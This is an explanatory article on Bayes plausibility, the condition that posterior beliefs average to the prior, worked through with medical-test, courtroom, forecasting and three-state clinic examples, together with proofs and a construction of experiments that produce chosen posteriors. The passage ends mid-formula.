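# Bayes plausibility: which distributions of posterior beliefs an experiment can produce

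## States, experiments and Bayes' rule

Bayes plausibility is a condition, used in statistics, game theory and economics, on how a person's beliefs can change when evidence arrives. Someone about to learn the result of a test can list the beliefs they might end up with and the chance of each. The list is Bayes plausible when the average of those beliefs, weighted by their chances, equals the person's current belief. Some test can produce a list if and only if the list is Bayes plausible. Terstiege and Wasser (2023), in *Experiments versus distributions of posteriors*, find versions of this result in the statistical comparison of experiments, in the theory of repeated games, where players give away private information through their moves, and in Bayesian persuasion, the branch of economics that studies how one person can influence another by choosing what information to provide.

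### The state, the prior and the experiment

A doctor has a patient who may have a disease. The unknown fact is the *state*, ω, and Ω is the set of its possible values, here ill and healthy. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, that add up to one. The *prior*, μ0, is the doctor's belief before seeing any evidence. If the doctor knows only that one in four patients of this kind has the disease, then μ0(ill) = 0.25 and μ0(healthy) = 0.75.

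With two states, a single number specifies a belief, so "a belief of 0.25" can mean "a probability of 0.25 that the patient is ill". Beliefs about three or more states require more than one number. Mathematicians write Δ(Ω) for the set of all possible beliefs about Ω. For two states, this set is a line segment from "certainly healthy" to "certainly ill". For three states, it is a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

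An *experiment*, π, consists of a set S of possible outcomes, called *signals*, and the probability π(s|ω) of each signal s in each state ω. The doctor's test has two signals, positive and negative. It comes out positive for 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy, so π(positive|ill) = 0.75 and π(positive|healthy) = 0.25, and the probabilities of a negative are 0.25 and 0.75. In a table of these four numbers with one row for each state, each row has to add up to one because every patient gets a result. The columns also add up to one here, but they don't have to. A test that came out positive for 75% of the ill and 10% of the healthy would also be an experiment, and its columns would add up to 0.85 and 1.15.

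An experiment in this sense need not take place in a laboratory. Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, apply the same four numbers to a drug. The state is whether the drug is good or bad, and the signal is whether a patient who takes it recovers, which happens with probability 3/4 if the drug is good and 1/4 if it is bad. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) treats any statistical relationship between truth and data as an experiment. One example is a school's grading policy, where the state is a student's ability and the signal is the grade. Another is a police force's patrol habits, where the state is whether an officer is waiting on a given mile of road and the signal is which mile it is. A driver who knows these habits can use the milestone to judge how likely it is that an officer is there.

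Authors use different names for an experiment. Kamenica lists signal, signal structure, information structure, experiment, Blackwell experiment (after the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments in papers of the early 1950s) and data-generating process, and computer scientists and some economists also use "signaling scheme". The word "signal" is the most likely to mislead. In much of the persuasion literature it means the whole experiment, and a single outcome is a "signal realization". In this report, a signal is always one outcome, such as a positive result. Notation also varies. For example, *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) uses Θ for the set of states and Ω for the set of signals.

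### Bayes' rule

Multiplying the prior probability of each state by the test's rates in that state gives the probability of every combination of state and signal.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Healthy | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The entry for an ill patient with a positive result is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The row totals equal the prior, and the column totals are the overall probabilities of each result: 0.375 for a positive and 0.625 for a negative. Kamenica points out that one could instead define an experiment by such a joint table, provided its row totals match the prior. The two definitions contain the same information, since dividing each row by its total recovers the test's rates.

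The *posterior*, μ_s, is the belief after signal s. To find it, the doctor keeps only the column for the signal that came up and rescales it so that it adds up to one. That is all Bayes' rule amounts to, and as a formula it reads

μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) μ0(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s|ω′) μ0(ω′),

where the sum underneath runs over all the states and equals the total probability of the signal. After a positive result the probability of illness is 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5. After a negative it is 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1.

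Of sixteen typical patients, four are ill, and three of those four test positive. Three of the twelve healthy patients also test positive. So six patients test positive, three of whom are ill, and ten test negative, one of whom is ill.

Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which is often quicker to use. The odds of illness after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the signal among the ill divided by its probability among the healthy. The doctor starts at odds of 1 to 3. A positive result is three times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, so it brings the odds to 1 to 1. A negative result is a third as likely, so it brings the odds to 1 to 9 instead.

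The odds form also helps explain base-rate neglect, the common mistake of treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds and ignoring the prior. Liang illustrates it with a condition that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 19, but the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99 and the probability that the person has the condition is only about 16%.

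Bayes' rule does not define a posterior belief for a signal whose total probability is zero, because the formula would divide by zero. Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, therefore applies the rule only to signals with positive probability. This restriction does not affect the distribution of posterior beliefs, since a signal that never occurs contributes nothing to it.

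### The posterior before the result is in

Once the result is known, the posterior is a definite number. Before that it is a random quantity, just as the result is. The doctor who has ordered the test but not yet opened the envelope can say: with probability 0.375 I shall believe 0.5, and with probability 0.625 I shall believe 0.1. This is the *distribution of posteriors*, τ, for the medical test:

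τ(0.5) = 0.375 and τ(0.1) = 0.625.

Some authors use a different name for it; *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024), for example, uses "random posterior". The example involves two layers of probability that are easy to confuse. The numbers 0.5 and 0.1 are beliefs about the patient, while 0.375 and 0.625 are the respective chances of coming to hold those beliefs.

Under the assumptions made here, the resulting beliefs are what Kamenica calls well calibrated, meaning that among all the cases in which a person ends up with a given belief, the state should turn out to be ω as often as that belief implies. Of the sixteen patients, for example, the doctor ends up giving ten a 0.1 probability of being ill, and one of those ten is ill.

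Different experiments give the same doctor different distributions of posterior beliefs. A useless test, equally likely to come out positive whether or not the patient is ill, leaves the doctor's belief at 0.25 whatever the result, so τ puts all its probability on the prior. A perfect test moves the belief to 1 with probability 0.25 and to 0 with probability 0.75. The 75/25 test lies between these two.

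There is one complication in passing from signals to τ, which is that two signals can lead to the same posterior. Suppose the laboratory grades its positives as strong or weak. A strong positive comes up for 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, a weak one for 15% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, and negatives are as before. The grades sound informative. Yet both have a likelihood ratio of 3, so the doctor ends up at 0.5 after either. The strong positive has a total probability of 0.3 and the weak one of 0.075, and τ merges them: it gives the belief 0.5 the probability 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.375, exactly as it did for the ungraded test. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, put the general rule in words: the probability of a belief under τ is the total probability of all the signals that induce it. In symbols,

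τ(μ) = Σ_{s: μ_s = μ} Σ_ω π(s|ω) μ0(ω),

where the outer sum takes in only those signals whose posterior is μ. So τ is a list of beliefs, and it keeps no record of which signal led to which belief.

### What the doctor has to know

A doctor can make these calculations only by knowing the prior, knowing the experiment and updating by Bayes' rule. Knowing the experiment means knowing how every signal comes about, including the absence of one. Suppose the laboratory passes on all positives but loses half of the negatives, at random and regardless of the patient's health. The doctor then hears nothing about 12.5% of ill patients and 37.5% of healthy ones. A doctor who knows about the losses should lower the probability of illness to 0.1 on hearing nothing, just as after a negative result. A doctor who does not know about them will stay at 0.25, so τ computed from the true experiment does not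 correctly describe that doctor's posterior beliefs.

Economic models usually assume that the receiver knows which experiment produced the signal. In the model of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the receiver sees which experiment the sender has chosen, and the sender can neither distort nor hide the signal. The sender may choose a slanted experiment, but the receiver can see how it is slanted.

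This requirement seems reasonable for a licensed medical test with published error rates. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* describes a harder case, a patient who expects to read a research paper about her own condition. She may be unable to imagine beforehand what the study could find or what methods it might use, so she can hardly assign a probability to each finding in each state. The requirement fails outright when the information comes as a complete surprise. People also depart from Bayes' rule when they do know the experiment. Azrieli and Das cite ample evidence of this, including a tendency to change beliefs too little in response to new information.

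Two further assumptions are for convenience. The sets of states and signals are finite, so that sums suffice. The prior gives every state a positive probability, which loses no generality. By Bayes' rule, a doctor who starts out certain that a patient does not have some rare disease will still be certain after any test result, so that disease can be left out of the set of states.

### Which distributions can arise

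So far we have calculated the distribution of posteriors from a prior and an experiment. It is harder to tell whether any experiment produces a given distribution. Suppose a hospital wants a test that leaves its doctors with a 0.5 probability of illness half of the time and 0.1 the other half. This would give them more cases in which illness is a serious possibility than the 75/25 test does. Trying different error rates might turn up such a test, but repeated failures would not prove that none exists.

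The central theorem settles all such questions at once: given the prior, some experiment produces a distribution of posteriors τ if and only if the posteriors, each weighted by its probability under τ, average to the prior, that is, if and only if

Σ_μ τ(μ) μ = μ0.

Kamenica and Gentzkow named the condition Bayes plausible and stressed that it is the only restriction that Bayesian rationality places on τ. The mathematics is older than the name. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, note that the condition is also known as the martingale property, after random quantities whose expected future value is their present one. Every experiment satisfies the condition because the row totals of the joint table always equal the prior. The converse, that every distribution satisfying the condition comes from some experiment, is more surprising, and the proof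 constructs the experiment by running Bayes' rule backwards.

The 75/25 test meets the condition because its average posterior, 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.25, equals the prior. The hospital asked for posteriors of 0.5 and 0.1 in equal shares, which average 0.3, so no test can produce them when doctors start at 0.25. If the hospital will accept 0.5 half of the time and 0 the other half, the average is 0.25 and a suitable test must exist. One such test is positive for all of the ill and a third of the healthy.

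## Why posterior beliefs average to the prior

Every experiment produces a Bayes plausible distribution of posteriors, and with finitely many states and signals the proof takes two lines of algebra. Write P(s) for the total probability of signal s, which is a column total in the doctor's table and also the denominator of Bayes' rule. To average the posteriors, multiply each one by the probability of its signal and add up the results. For one state ω and one signal s, the multiplication gives

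P(s) μ_s(ω) = P(s) × π(s|ω) μ0(ω) / P(s) = π(s|ω) μ0(ω).

The denominator cancels, and what remains is the probability that the state is ω and the signal is s, a single cell of the joint table. Adding over all the signals gives

Σ_s P(s) μ_s(ω) = Σ_s π(s|ω) μ0(ω) = μ0(ω) Σ_s π(s|ω) = μ0(ω).

The prior μ0(ω) moves outside the sum because it does not depend on the signal. The last step holds because every state produces some signal, so the probabilities π(s|ω) sum to 1 over s. This is true for every state ω, so the average posterior belief equals the prior.

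Signals that never occur add nothing to the sum. The distribution τ merges signals that lead to the same posterior, which does not change the average.

In the medical test, a positive contributes 0.1875 to the average probability of illness and a negative contributes 0.0625, which are the two cells in the row for the ill. Liang sets the general case of two states and two signals as an exercise. Let m be the prior probability of illness, and let the test be positive for a share a of the ill and a share b of the healthy. A positive then has probability ma + (1 − m)b and leads to the posterior ma / (ma + (1 − m)b), so it contributes ma. A negative contributes m(1 − a), so the total is m for any a and b. The false positive rate b affects how often and how far the doctor's belief moves, but not its average.

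The same fact follows from the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a set of group averages, weighted by the size of the groups, is the overall average. The mean height of a school's pupils, for example, is the weighted average of the mean heights of its classes. Let 1_A be a quantity that equals 1 if an event A is true and 0 if it is false. Its expected value is the prior probability of A, and its expected value given the signal is the posterior probability of A. The law then reads

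E[E[1_A | s]] = E[1_A],

so the expected posterior probability of A is its prior probability. Liang proves the martingale property in this way and adds an informal reason for it: people who expect more information to change their minds should have changed them already. The event A can be a single state or a group of states, such as all the infectious diseases a patient might have.

### What the property rules out

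Because the posteriors average to the prior, the changes in belief, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. The doctor's belief rises by 0.25 after a positive result, which has probability 0.375, and falls by 0.15 after a negative result, which has probability 0.625. Both products are 0.09375, so the rise and fall cancel. If one result of a test would raise the doctor's belief, another must therefore lower it, and no test can make the doctor expect a higher belief on average.

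*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies this to the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If an imprisoned woman was afraid, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she was calm, they took that as proof too, since witches supposedly put on a bold front. But a prisoner is either afraid or not, so if one raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it. Someone who hears of a single trial sees only one of the two inferences and may miss the mistake.

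The property applies to the probability of a fixed proposition, such as that the patient is ill. Before a perfect test, the doctor knows that the result will remove any doubt about the patient's condition, but cannot expect it to raise the probability of illness on average. The posterior probability of illness will be 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 with probability 0.75, which averages to 0.25.

### How often a belief can reach a given level

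The average also limits how often a belief can climb to a high value. Suppose a belief starts at p, and let r be the probability that it ends at q or more, where q is above p. Those cases contribute at least rq to the average posterior. The remaining cases contribute at least zero, because no probability is negative. The average is p, so p ≥ rq, and therefore

r ≤ p / q.

With a prior of 0.25, the probability of reaching a posterior of 0.5 or more is at most one half. The 75/25 test raises the doctor's belief to 0.5 with probability 0.375. An experiment reaches the bound only if every posterior it produces is either q or 0, as with the test that is positive for all of the ill and a third of the healthy. By the same argument applied to the probability that the proposition is false, a belief falls from p to q or less with probability at most (1 − p) / (1 − q). Someone who is 90% sure of a theory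 should therefore expect at most a 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 chance of being 50% sure or less after the next experiment.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a prosecutor reaches the first bound. A judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent. Of a hundred defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge's belief in those cases is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, which is the maximum possible, 0.3 / 0.5. The judge's average belief is still 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the verdict depends only on whether the belief reaches 0.5.

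The bound also applies when news keeps arriving and the belief moves many times. Watching until the belief first reaches q and then stopping is a single experiment, so the probability that the belief ever reaches q is at most p / q. If the truth eventually comes out and the belief moves in small steps, the bound is exact, because every path either stops at q or ends at 0.

Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, tests a version of this on elections. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price can be read as a percentage probability. Suppose every candidate in a race starts below some price b. Someone who buys a contract on each candidate whose price reaches b pays b for each and collects 100, because exactly one candidate wins. If the bets are fair, the expected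 cost equals 100, so the expected number of candidates who ever reach b is 100 / b. Adding up p / q over all the candidates, where p is a candidate's starting probability and q is b / 100, gives the same answer, since the starting probabilities sum to one.

Commentators on the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination thought an unusually large number of candidates had risen and fallen. Aldous compared the highest prices of the sixteen leading candidates with the formula.

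| Price reached | Expected number of candidates | Observed number |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 16.6 | 6 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 10 |

The match is good at higher prices and looser at lower ones, where Aldous warns that prices tend to overstate the true probability. Aldous also treats the idea that market prices behave like conditional probabilities as a hypothesis to be checked against data. A price is a balance between buyers and sellers with different beliefs, and no one calculates it using Bayes' rule.

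Sports commentators make a similar mistake when they treat it as remarkable that a team had a 90% chance of winning and still lost. In *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculate how often this should happen. If the forecast moves smoothly, a team that starts with win probability p reaches x with probability p / x. It then loses with probability 1 − x, so the probability that it reaches x and loses is p(1 − x) / x. For its opponent, which starts at 1 − p, the probability is (1 − p)(1 − x) / x. The sum is (1 − x) / x, which does not depend on p. At x = 0.9 it equals one ninth, so in about 11% of games the eventual loser should at some point have had a 90% chance, provided that neither team started above 90%. Forecasts that jump should show somewhat fewer such games, because a forecast can jump past 90% or straight to a win.

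Pipping-Gamón and Wyner then compared this benchmark with the live win probabilities that ESPN published for 1,832 NFL football games and 8,261 NBA basketball games between 2018 and 2024. For each game they checked whether the loser's highest win probability was among the most extreme 10% that the benchmark allows. This was true of 8.6% of NFL games, which is consistent with sound forecasts. It was true of 13.1% of NBA games, which is far too many to be chance in so large a sample. ESPN's NBA forecasts may have overreacted to events on the court, but flaws in the published series could also produce the excess.

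### Predictable direction, unpredictable mean

The martingale property means that the average change in a belief is zero, but the belief can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. The doctor who orders the 75/25 test already knows that the belief will probably fall, since the test is negative with probability 0.625. A rise is less likely but would be larger, so the average change is still zero.

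Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that a volcano will erupt within the next ten days, spread evenly at 1% for each day. If it erupts tomorrow, the forecast rises to 100%. If it does not, the forecast falls to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.1%. The expected forecast for tomorrow is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0909 = 0.10, the same as today's, even though the forecaster is 99% sure that tomorrow's forecast will be lower. After five quiet days the forecast is 5.3%, and after nine it is 1.1%. There is a 90% chance that the volcano will not erupt in the ten days and the forecast will fall every day until it reaches zero.

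*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2022) uses such questions to argue against the common view that a rational forecast should be as likely to go up as down. A forecaster who expects the drift would be wrong to lower the number to 5% today, as that view implies they should, because volcanoes of this kind still erupt in one case out of ten.

Lewis argues that the pattern extends well beyond deadlines. In January 2022 a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. If the forecaster could learn the result immediately, the forecast would go to 100% with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so a rise is more likely than a fall. The same tends to be true of partial information. The next piece of news might move the forecast to 63% if favourable and to 54% if not, and these average to 60% only if favourable news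 is twice as likely as unfavourable news. A well-informed forecaster should therefore expect to see a run of small rises.

This is a tendency, and some experiments reverse it. Suppose the favourite has a 60% chance of winning, and a certain endorsement would come in a third of the cases in which the favourite wins and in none of the others. The endorsement arrives with probability 0.2 and raises the forecast to 100%. Otherwise the forecast falls to 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, so the favourite's chances go down four times out of five. Lewis's claim therefore needs its qualification, "all else equal".

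A steady trend is thus poor evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly. Lewis recommends instead checking calibration over many questions, for both first forecasts and heavily revised ones. Crediting people whose opinions the crowd later adopts is just as misleading. Suppose that the consensus correctly gives 90% to each of ten events and that a rival forecaster says 99% every time. In nine cases out of ten the consensus will move towards the rival, who will seem to have been ahead of it. Yet under the Brier score, a sum of squared errors in which lower is better, the rival averages 0.196 and the consensus 0.180, because the rival's one miss adds more error than the nine correct forecasts save.

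### Averages within a state

The doctor's posterior beliefs average to the prior across all patients, but not among the ill or the healthy separately. Three quarters of ill patients test positive, which raises the doctor's belief that they are ill to 0.5, and one quarter test negative, which lowers it to 0.1. The average belief for ill patients is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. Among healthy patients, a quarter test positive and three quarters test negative, so the average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Since a quarter of all patients are ill, the overall average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25, which equals the prior.

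The averages differ because high beliefs in illness are more common among the ill. The first line of the proof above says by exactly how much. Dividing it by μ0(ω), and adding together the signals that lead to the same posterior μ, gives

Pr(μ | ω) = τ(μ) × μ(ω) / μ0(ω),

an identity that Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, use to study what several people can come to believe. A belief that doubles the probability of the true state is twice as common in that state as it is overall. The doctor reaches 0.5, twice the prior, with probability 0.375 overall and 0.75 among the ill.

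With this identity it is easy to prove that the average probability given to the true state never falls below its prior. If ω is the true state, the average is

Σ_μ Pr(μ | ω) μ(ω) = Σ_μ τ(μ) μ(ω)² / μ0(ω).

The sum on the right is the overall average of the squared belief, divided by the prior. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, and the overall average of μ(ω) is μ0(ω) by the martingale property. So the expression equals

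μ0(ω) + Var(μ(ω)) / μ0(ω),

where the variance is taken under τ. A variance is never negative, which proves the claim, and it is zero only if no signal changes the probability of ω. In the medical test the variance is 0.375 × 0.25² + 0.625 × 0.15² = 0.0375. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.15, the distance from the prior to 0.4.

When ω is false, the average belief in ω falls by Var(μ(ω)) / (1 − μ0(ω)), which is 0.05 here. So a gain of 0.15 for a quarter of the patients balances a loss of 0.05 for the rest. The gain and the loss are equal only when the prior is one half. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which a hypothesis has a prior of 0.50, and its posterior averages 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false.

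Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the inequality differently, using logarithms. Their proof also gives the stronger result that the average logarithm of the belief in the true state never falls. They asked many colleagues in economics and statistics about the inequality, and none had known it, though none was surprised. Yet it follows quickly from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 and credited to Alan Turing.

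Their example shows how modest the guarantee is. Alice assigns probability 0.1 to a die being loaded. If it is loaded, a five comes up with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6, and each other face with probability 4/25. She throws it once. A five raises her belief that the die is loaded to 2/17, about 0.118, and any other face lowers it to 8/83, about 0.096. If the die is loaded, the throw has an 80% chance of moving her away from the truth. Her average belief still rises, to 0.1006, because a five raises her belief by almost five times as much as any other face lowers it.

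An informed observer can expect someone else's belief to rise without violating the martingale property, because the two people weight the signals differently. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, illustrate this with Alice, who does not know the state, and Carroll, who does. Alice weights each signal by its overall probability and expects no change in her belief. Carroll knows that the state is γ, so she weights each signal by its probability in γ and expects Alice's belief in γ to rise. Alice cannot use Carroll's weights because she does not know the state. If Alice represents a market and her belief sets the price of a share, Carroll should buy before the next quarterly report, even though Alice expects no change in the price.

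Carroll does not need to be certain for this to work. Suppose a hospital director thinks that 40% of the doctor's patients are ill. The director expects a positive result 45% of the time, and so expects the doctor's belief to average 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.28, whereas the doctor expects it to average 0.25.

With more than two states, knowing the exact state can reverse the conclusion. In an example by Hart and Rinott, three states α, β and γ are equally likely, and a test is positive with probability 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. Suppose α is no infection, β a bacterial infection and γ a viral one. The prior probability of an infection is 2/3. A positive result raises it to 10/13 and a negative lowers it to 6/11. Among all infected patients the average posterior is about 0.685, above the prior, as it must be. Among patients with a viral infection it is only 0.657. Positives are slightly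 rarer in that group than in the whole population (1/2 against 13/24), so on average the test makes the doctor less confident that these patients are infected, even though it raises the probability the doctor assigns to a viral infection.

The average belief in a false state can also rise. Among patients with no infection, the average probability of a viral infection rises from 0.333 to about 0.343, because negative results are common in this group and a negative result slightly raises the probability of a virus. This cannot happen with only two states, since any gain in belief in the true state is an equal loss for the other. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, a companion paper with the same main title, show that with repeated coin tosses the average belief in a false state can rise and fall many times before it falls towards zero.

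## How to build an experiment that produces chosen posteriors

The other half of the central theorem is that every Bayes plausible distribution comes from some experiment. When the distribution has finitely many posteriors, the proof is a formula for the experiment and a short check that the formula works.

### The formula

Let τ be a Bayes plausible distribution of posteriors. Give the experiment one signal for each posterior and name the signal after the belief it should cause, so that signal s should lead to μ_s. In state ω, let s come up with probability

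π(s|ω) = τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω) / μ0(ω).

None of these numbers is negative. To describe an experiment, they must also add up to one in each state, and they do:

Σ_s π(s|ω) = Σ_s τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω) / μ0(ω) = μ0(ω) / μ0(ω) = 1.

The second step is the only one that uses Bayes plausibility, which lets us replace the average of the posteriors with the prior. If the average posterior probability of a state were higher than its prior probability, the signal probabilities in that state would add up to more than one.

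The experiment must also produce the intended beliefs under Bayes' rule. Multiplying π(s|ω) by μ0(ω) gives τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω), the joint probability of the state and the signal. Summing over the states gives τ(μ_s), the total probability of the signal, because the probabilities in μ_s add up to one. Dividing the joint probability by this total gives μ_s(ω), so signal s occurs with probability τ(μ_s) and leads to the belief μ_s.

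Milchtaich gets the formula by solving Bayes' rule for π(s|ω). We used the same expression above for the probability that an existing experiment leads to a belief in a given state. Here we use it to construct an experiment.

The formula recovers the 75/25 test from its posteriors. The doctor's prior is 0.25, and the posterior is 0.5 after a positive result, which has probability 0.375, and 0.1 after a negative result, which has probability 0.625. Among the ill, a positive result has probability 0.375 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.75 and a negative result 0.625 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.25. Among the healthy, a positive result has probability 0.375 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.25 and a negative result 0.625 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.75.

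In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prior probability of innocence is 0.7, and the judge is to reach a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6. The investigation must therefore incriminate 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7 of innocent defendants.

### Drawing the belief first

The formula is easier to remember if you picture labeling hospital beds before assigning patients to them. Suppose a ward has sixteen empty beds, six labeled "0.5" and ten labeled "0.1". The hospital then makes each label the correct probability of illness by putting three ill and three healthy patients in the first six beds, and one ill and nine healthy patients in the other ten. A visitor who sees only the label on a bed should believe it. The ward now holds four ill patients and twelve healthy ones, the same mix as the prior.

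In the ward, three of the four ill patients and three of the twelve healthy ones lie in beds marked 0.5. The test should therefore mark 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones "0.5", and the rest "0.1". A laboratory using these rates will produce the same ward without choosing who is admitted.

In general, the construction draws a belief μ with probability τ(μ) and then draws the state using the probabilities in μ, so the pair (μ, ω) occurs with probability τ(μ) μ(ω). The total probability of each state is its average posterior probability, and these totals match the prior if and only if τ is Bayes plausible. In an actual experiment the state comes first and the signal depends on it, but the same joint distribution describes either order. In a table of these joint probabilities with a row for each state and a column for each belief, dividing each column by its total gives the posteriors,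 and dividing each row by its total gives the experiment. Terstiege and Wasser cite a textbook by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir that states the result equivalently, as the existence of a joint distribution of states and posteriors.

### An example with three states

Suppose that a patient with a cough has a cold, influenza or pneumonia, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A clinic wants a test with three results, green, amber and red. Writing beliefs in the order cold, influenza, pneumonia, it would like the following:

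| Result | Intended posterior | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Amber | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.25 |
| Red | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.25 |

A green result would rule out pneumonia and a red one would rule out a cold. The average probability of a cold is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. For influenza it is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25, and for pneumonia 0 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. All three averages match the prior, so a test with these posteriors exists.

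Multiplying each posterior by its weight fills in the joint table.

| | Green | Amber | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Influenza | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities of green, amber and red in each state: (0.8, 0.2, 0) for a cold, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for influenza and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for pneumonia. Of twenty typical patients, ten have a cold, five have influenza and five have pneumonia. Eight patients with colds and two with influenza get a green result. Five patients get amber, of whom two have a cold, one has influenza and two have pneumonia. Two patients with influenza and three with pneumonia get red. A doctor who sees amber therefore assigns probabilities of 0.4 to a cold, 0.2 to influenza and 0.4 to pneumonia, as intended.

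The signal probabilities in the three states are the same lists of numbers as the three posteriors because the joint table in this example happens to be symmetric. Dividing its rows by their sums therefore gives the same numbers as dividing its columns by theirs. The two differ in the 75/25 test, where an ill patient tests positive with probability 0.75 and negative with probability 0.25, but the belief after a positive is (0.5, 0.5).

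### When the weights are wrong

Now suppose that the clinic asks for the same three beliefs but wants green a quarter of the time and amber half of the time. The posteriors then average (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), which is not the prior, and the formula gives these numbers:

| | Green | Amber | Red | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Influenza | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

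The laboratory would have to give results to 140% of the pneumonia patients and only 80% of those with a cold. Each sum in the table is the average posterior probability of the state divided by its prior probability. The posteriors the clinic requested for pneumonia are therefore too high, on average, for the number of pneumonia cases.

Rescaling each row to add up to one would give a valid experiment, but it would produce the wrong beliefs. Patients with a cold would get green half the time and those with influenza a fifth of the time, so the doctor's belief after green would be (0.83, 0.17, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2, 0). After amber, the probability of pneumonia would be 0.29 instead of 0.4. The rescaled test produces the intended beliefs only for a doctor whose prior is (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), the average of the posteriors the clinic asked for.

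A better repair keeps the three beliefs but makes them rarer. Dividing every number in the table by 1.4 makes the pneumonia row sum to one and leaves some probability unused in the other two rows. We can assign that probability to a fourth result, say "unclear". Five times out of seven, the test then produces one of the three beliefs, in the proportions the clinic wanted. The other two times it comes back unclear, which leads to the belief (0.75, 0.25, 0).

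### Which beliefs can go together

A clinic may care which beliefs its doctors end up with but not how much weight each belief gets. With three states, beliefs are points in a triangle. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which in a plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. An experiment can confine a doctor's beliefs to a given list if and only if the prior lies in the convex hull of the list. The prior lies there exactly when some weights average the listed beliefs to the prior, and the formula turns those weights into an experiment.

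For two states the hull is an interval, so the prior only has to lie between the lowest and highest beliefs on the list. With three states, checking each state this way is not enough. Suppose the clinic wants a test with just two results, leading to (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). For each illness, the prior probability lies between the two beliefs. But to average to the prior, the first result would need a weight of 0.5 for a cold, 0.625 for influenza and about 0.583 for pneumonia. No single weight works, because the hull of two points is the line segment between them and the prior lies slightly off it.

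Some beliefs on a list may end up with a weight of zero. A doctor who starts at 0.25 can have beliefs in the list 0.25 and 0.5 only by staying at 0.25, since nothing on the list is low enough to balance a rise. For every belief on the list to occur, the prior has to lie in the interior of the hull, away from its edges. (When the hull is a line segment, its interior is everything but the two ends.)

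Sometimes the list of beliefs determines the weights. The three beliefs in the clinic's test form a triangle, and a point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners in only one way. When the list has more beliefs than there are states, more than one set of weights usually works. A doctor with a prior of 0.25 can reach the beliefs 0, 0.1 and 0.5 with weights 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.4375, with weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or with weights 0, 0.625 and 0.375. The last two sets use only two beliefs each. This reflects a theorem of Carathéodory, which Milchtaich applies to signals. With n states, if the prior is an average of some list of beliefs, it is also an average of at most n of them. An experiment whose posteriors must come from a given list therefore never needs more signals than there are states.

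Any single belief μ can be a posterior, provided that the prior gives every state a positive probability, but there is a limit to how often. The formula cannot give a probability above one, so

τ(μ) ≤ μ0(ω) / μ(ω)

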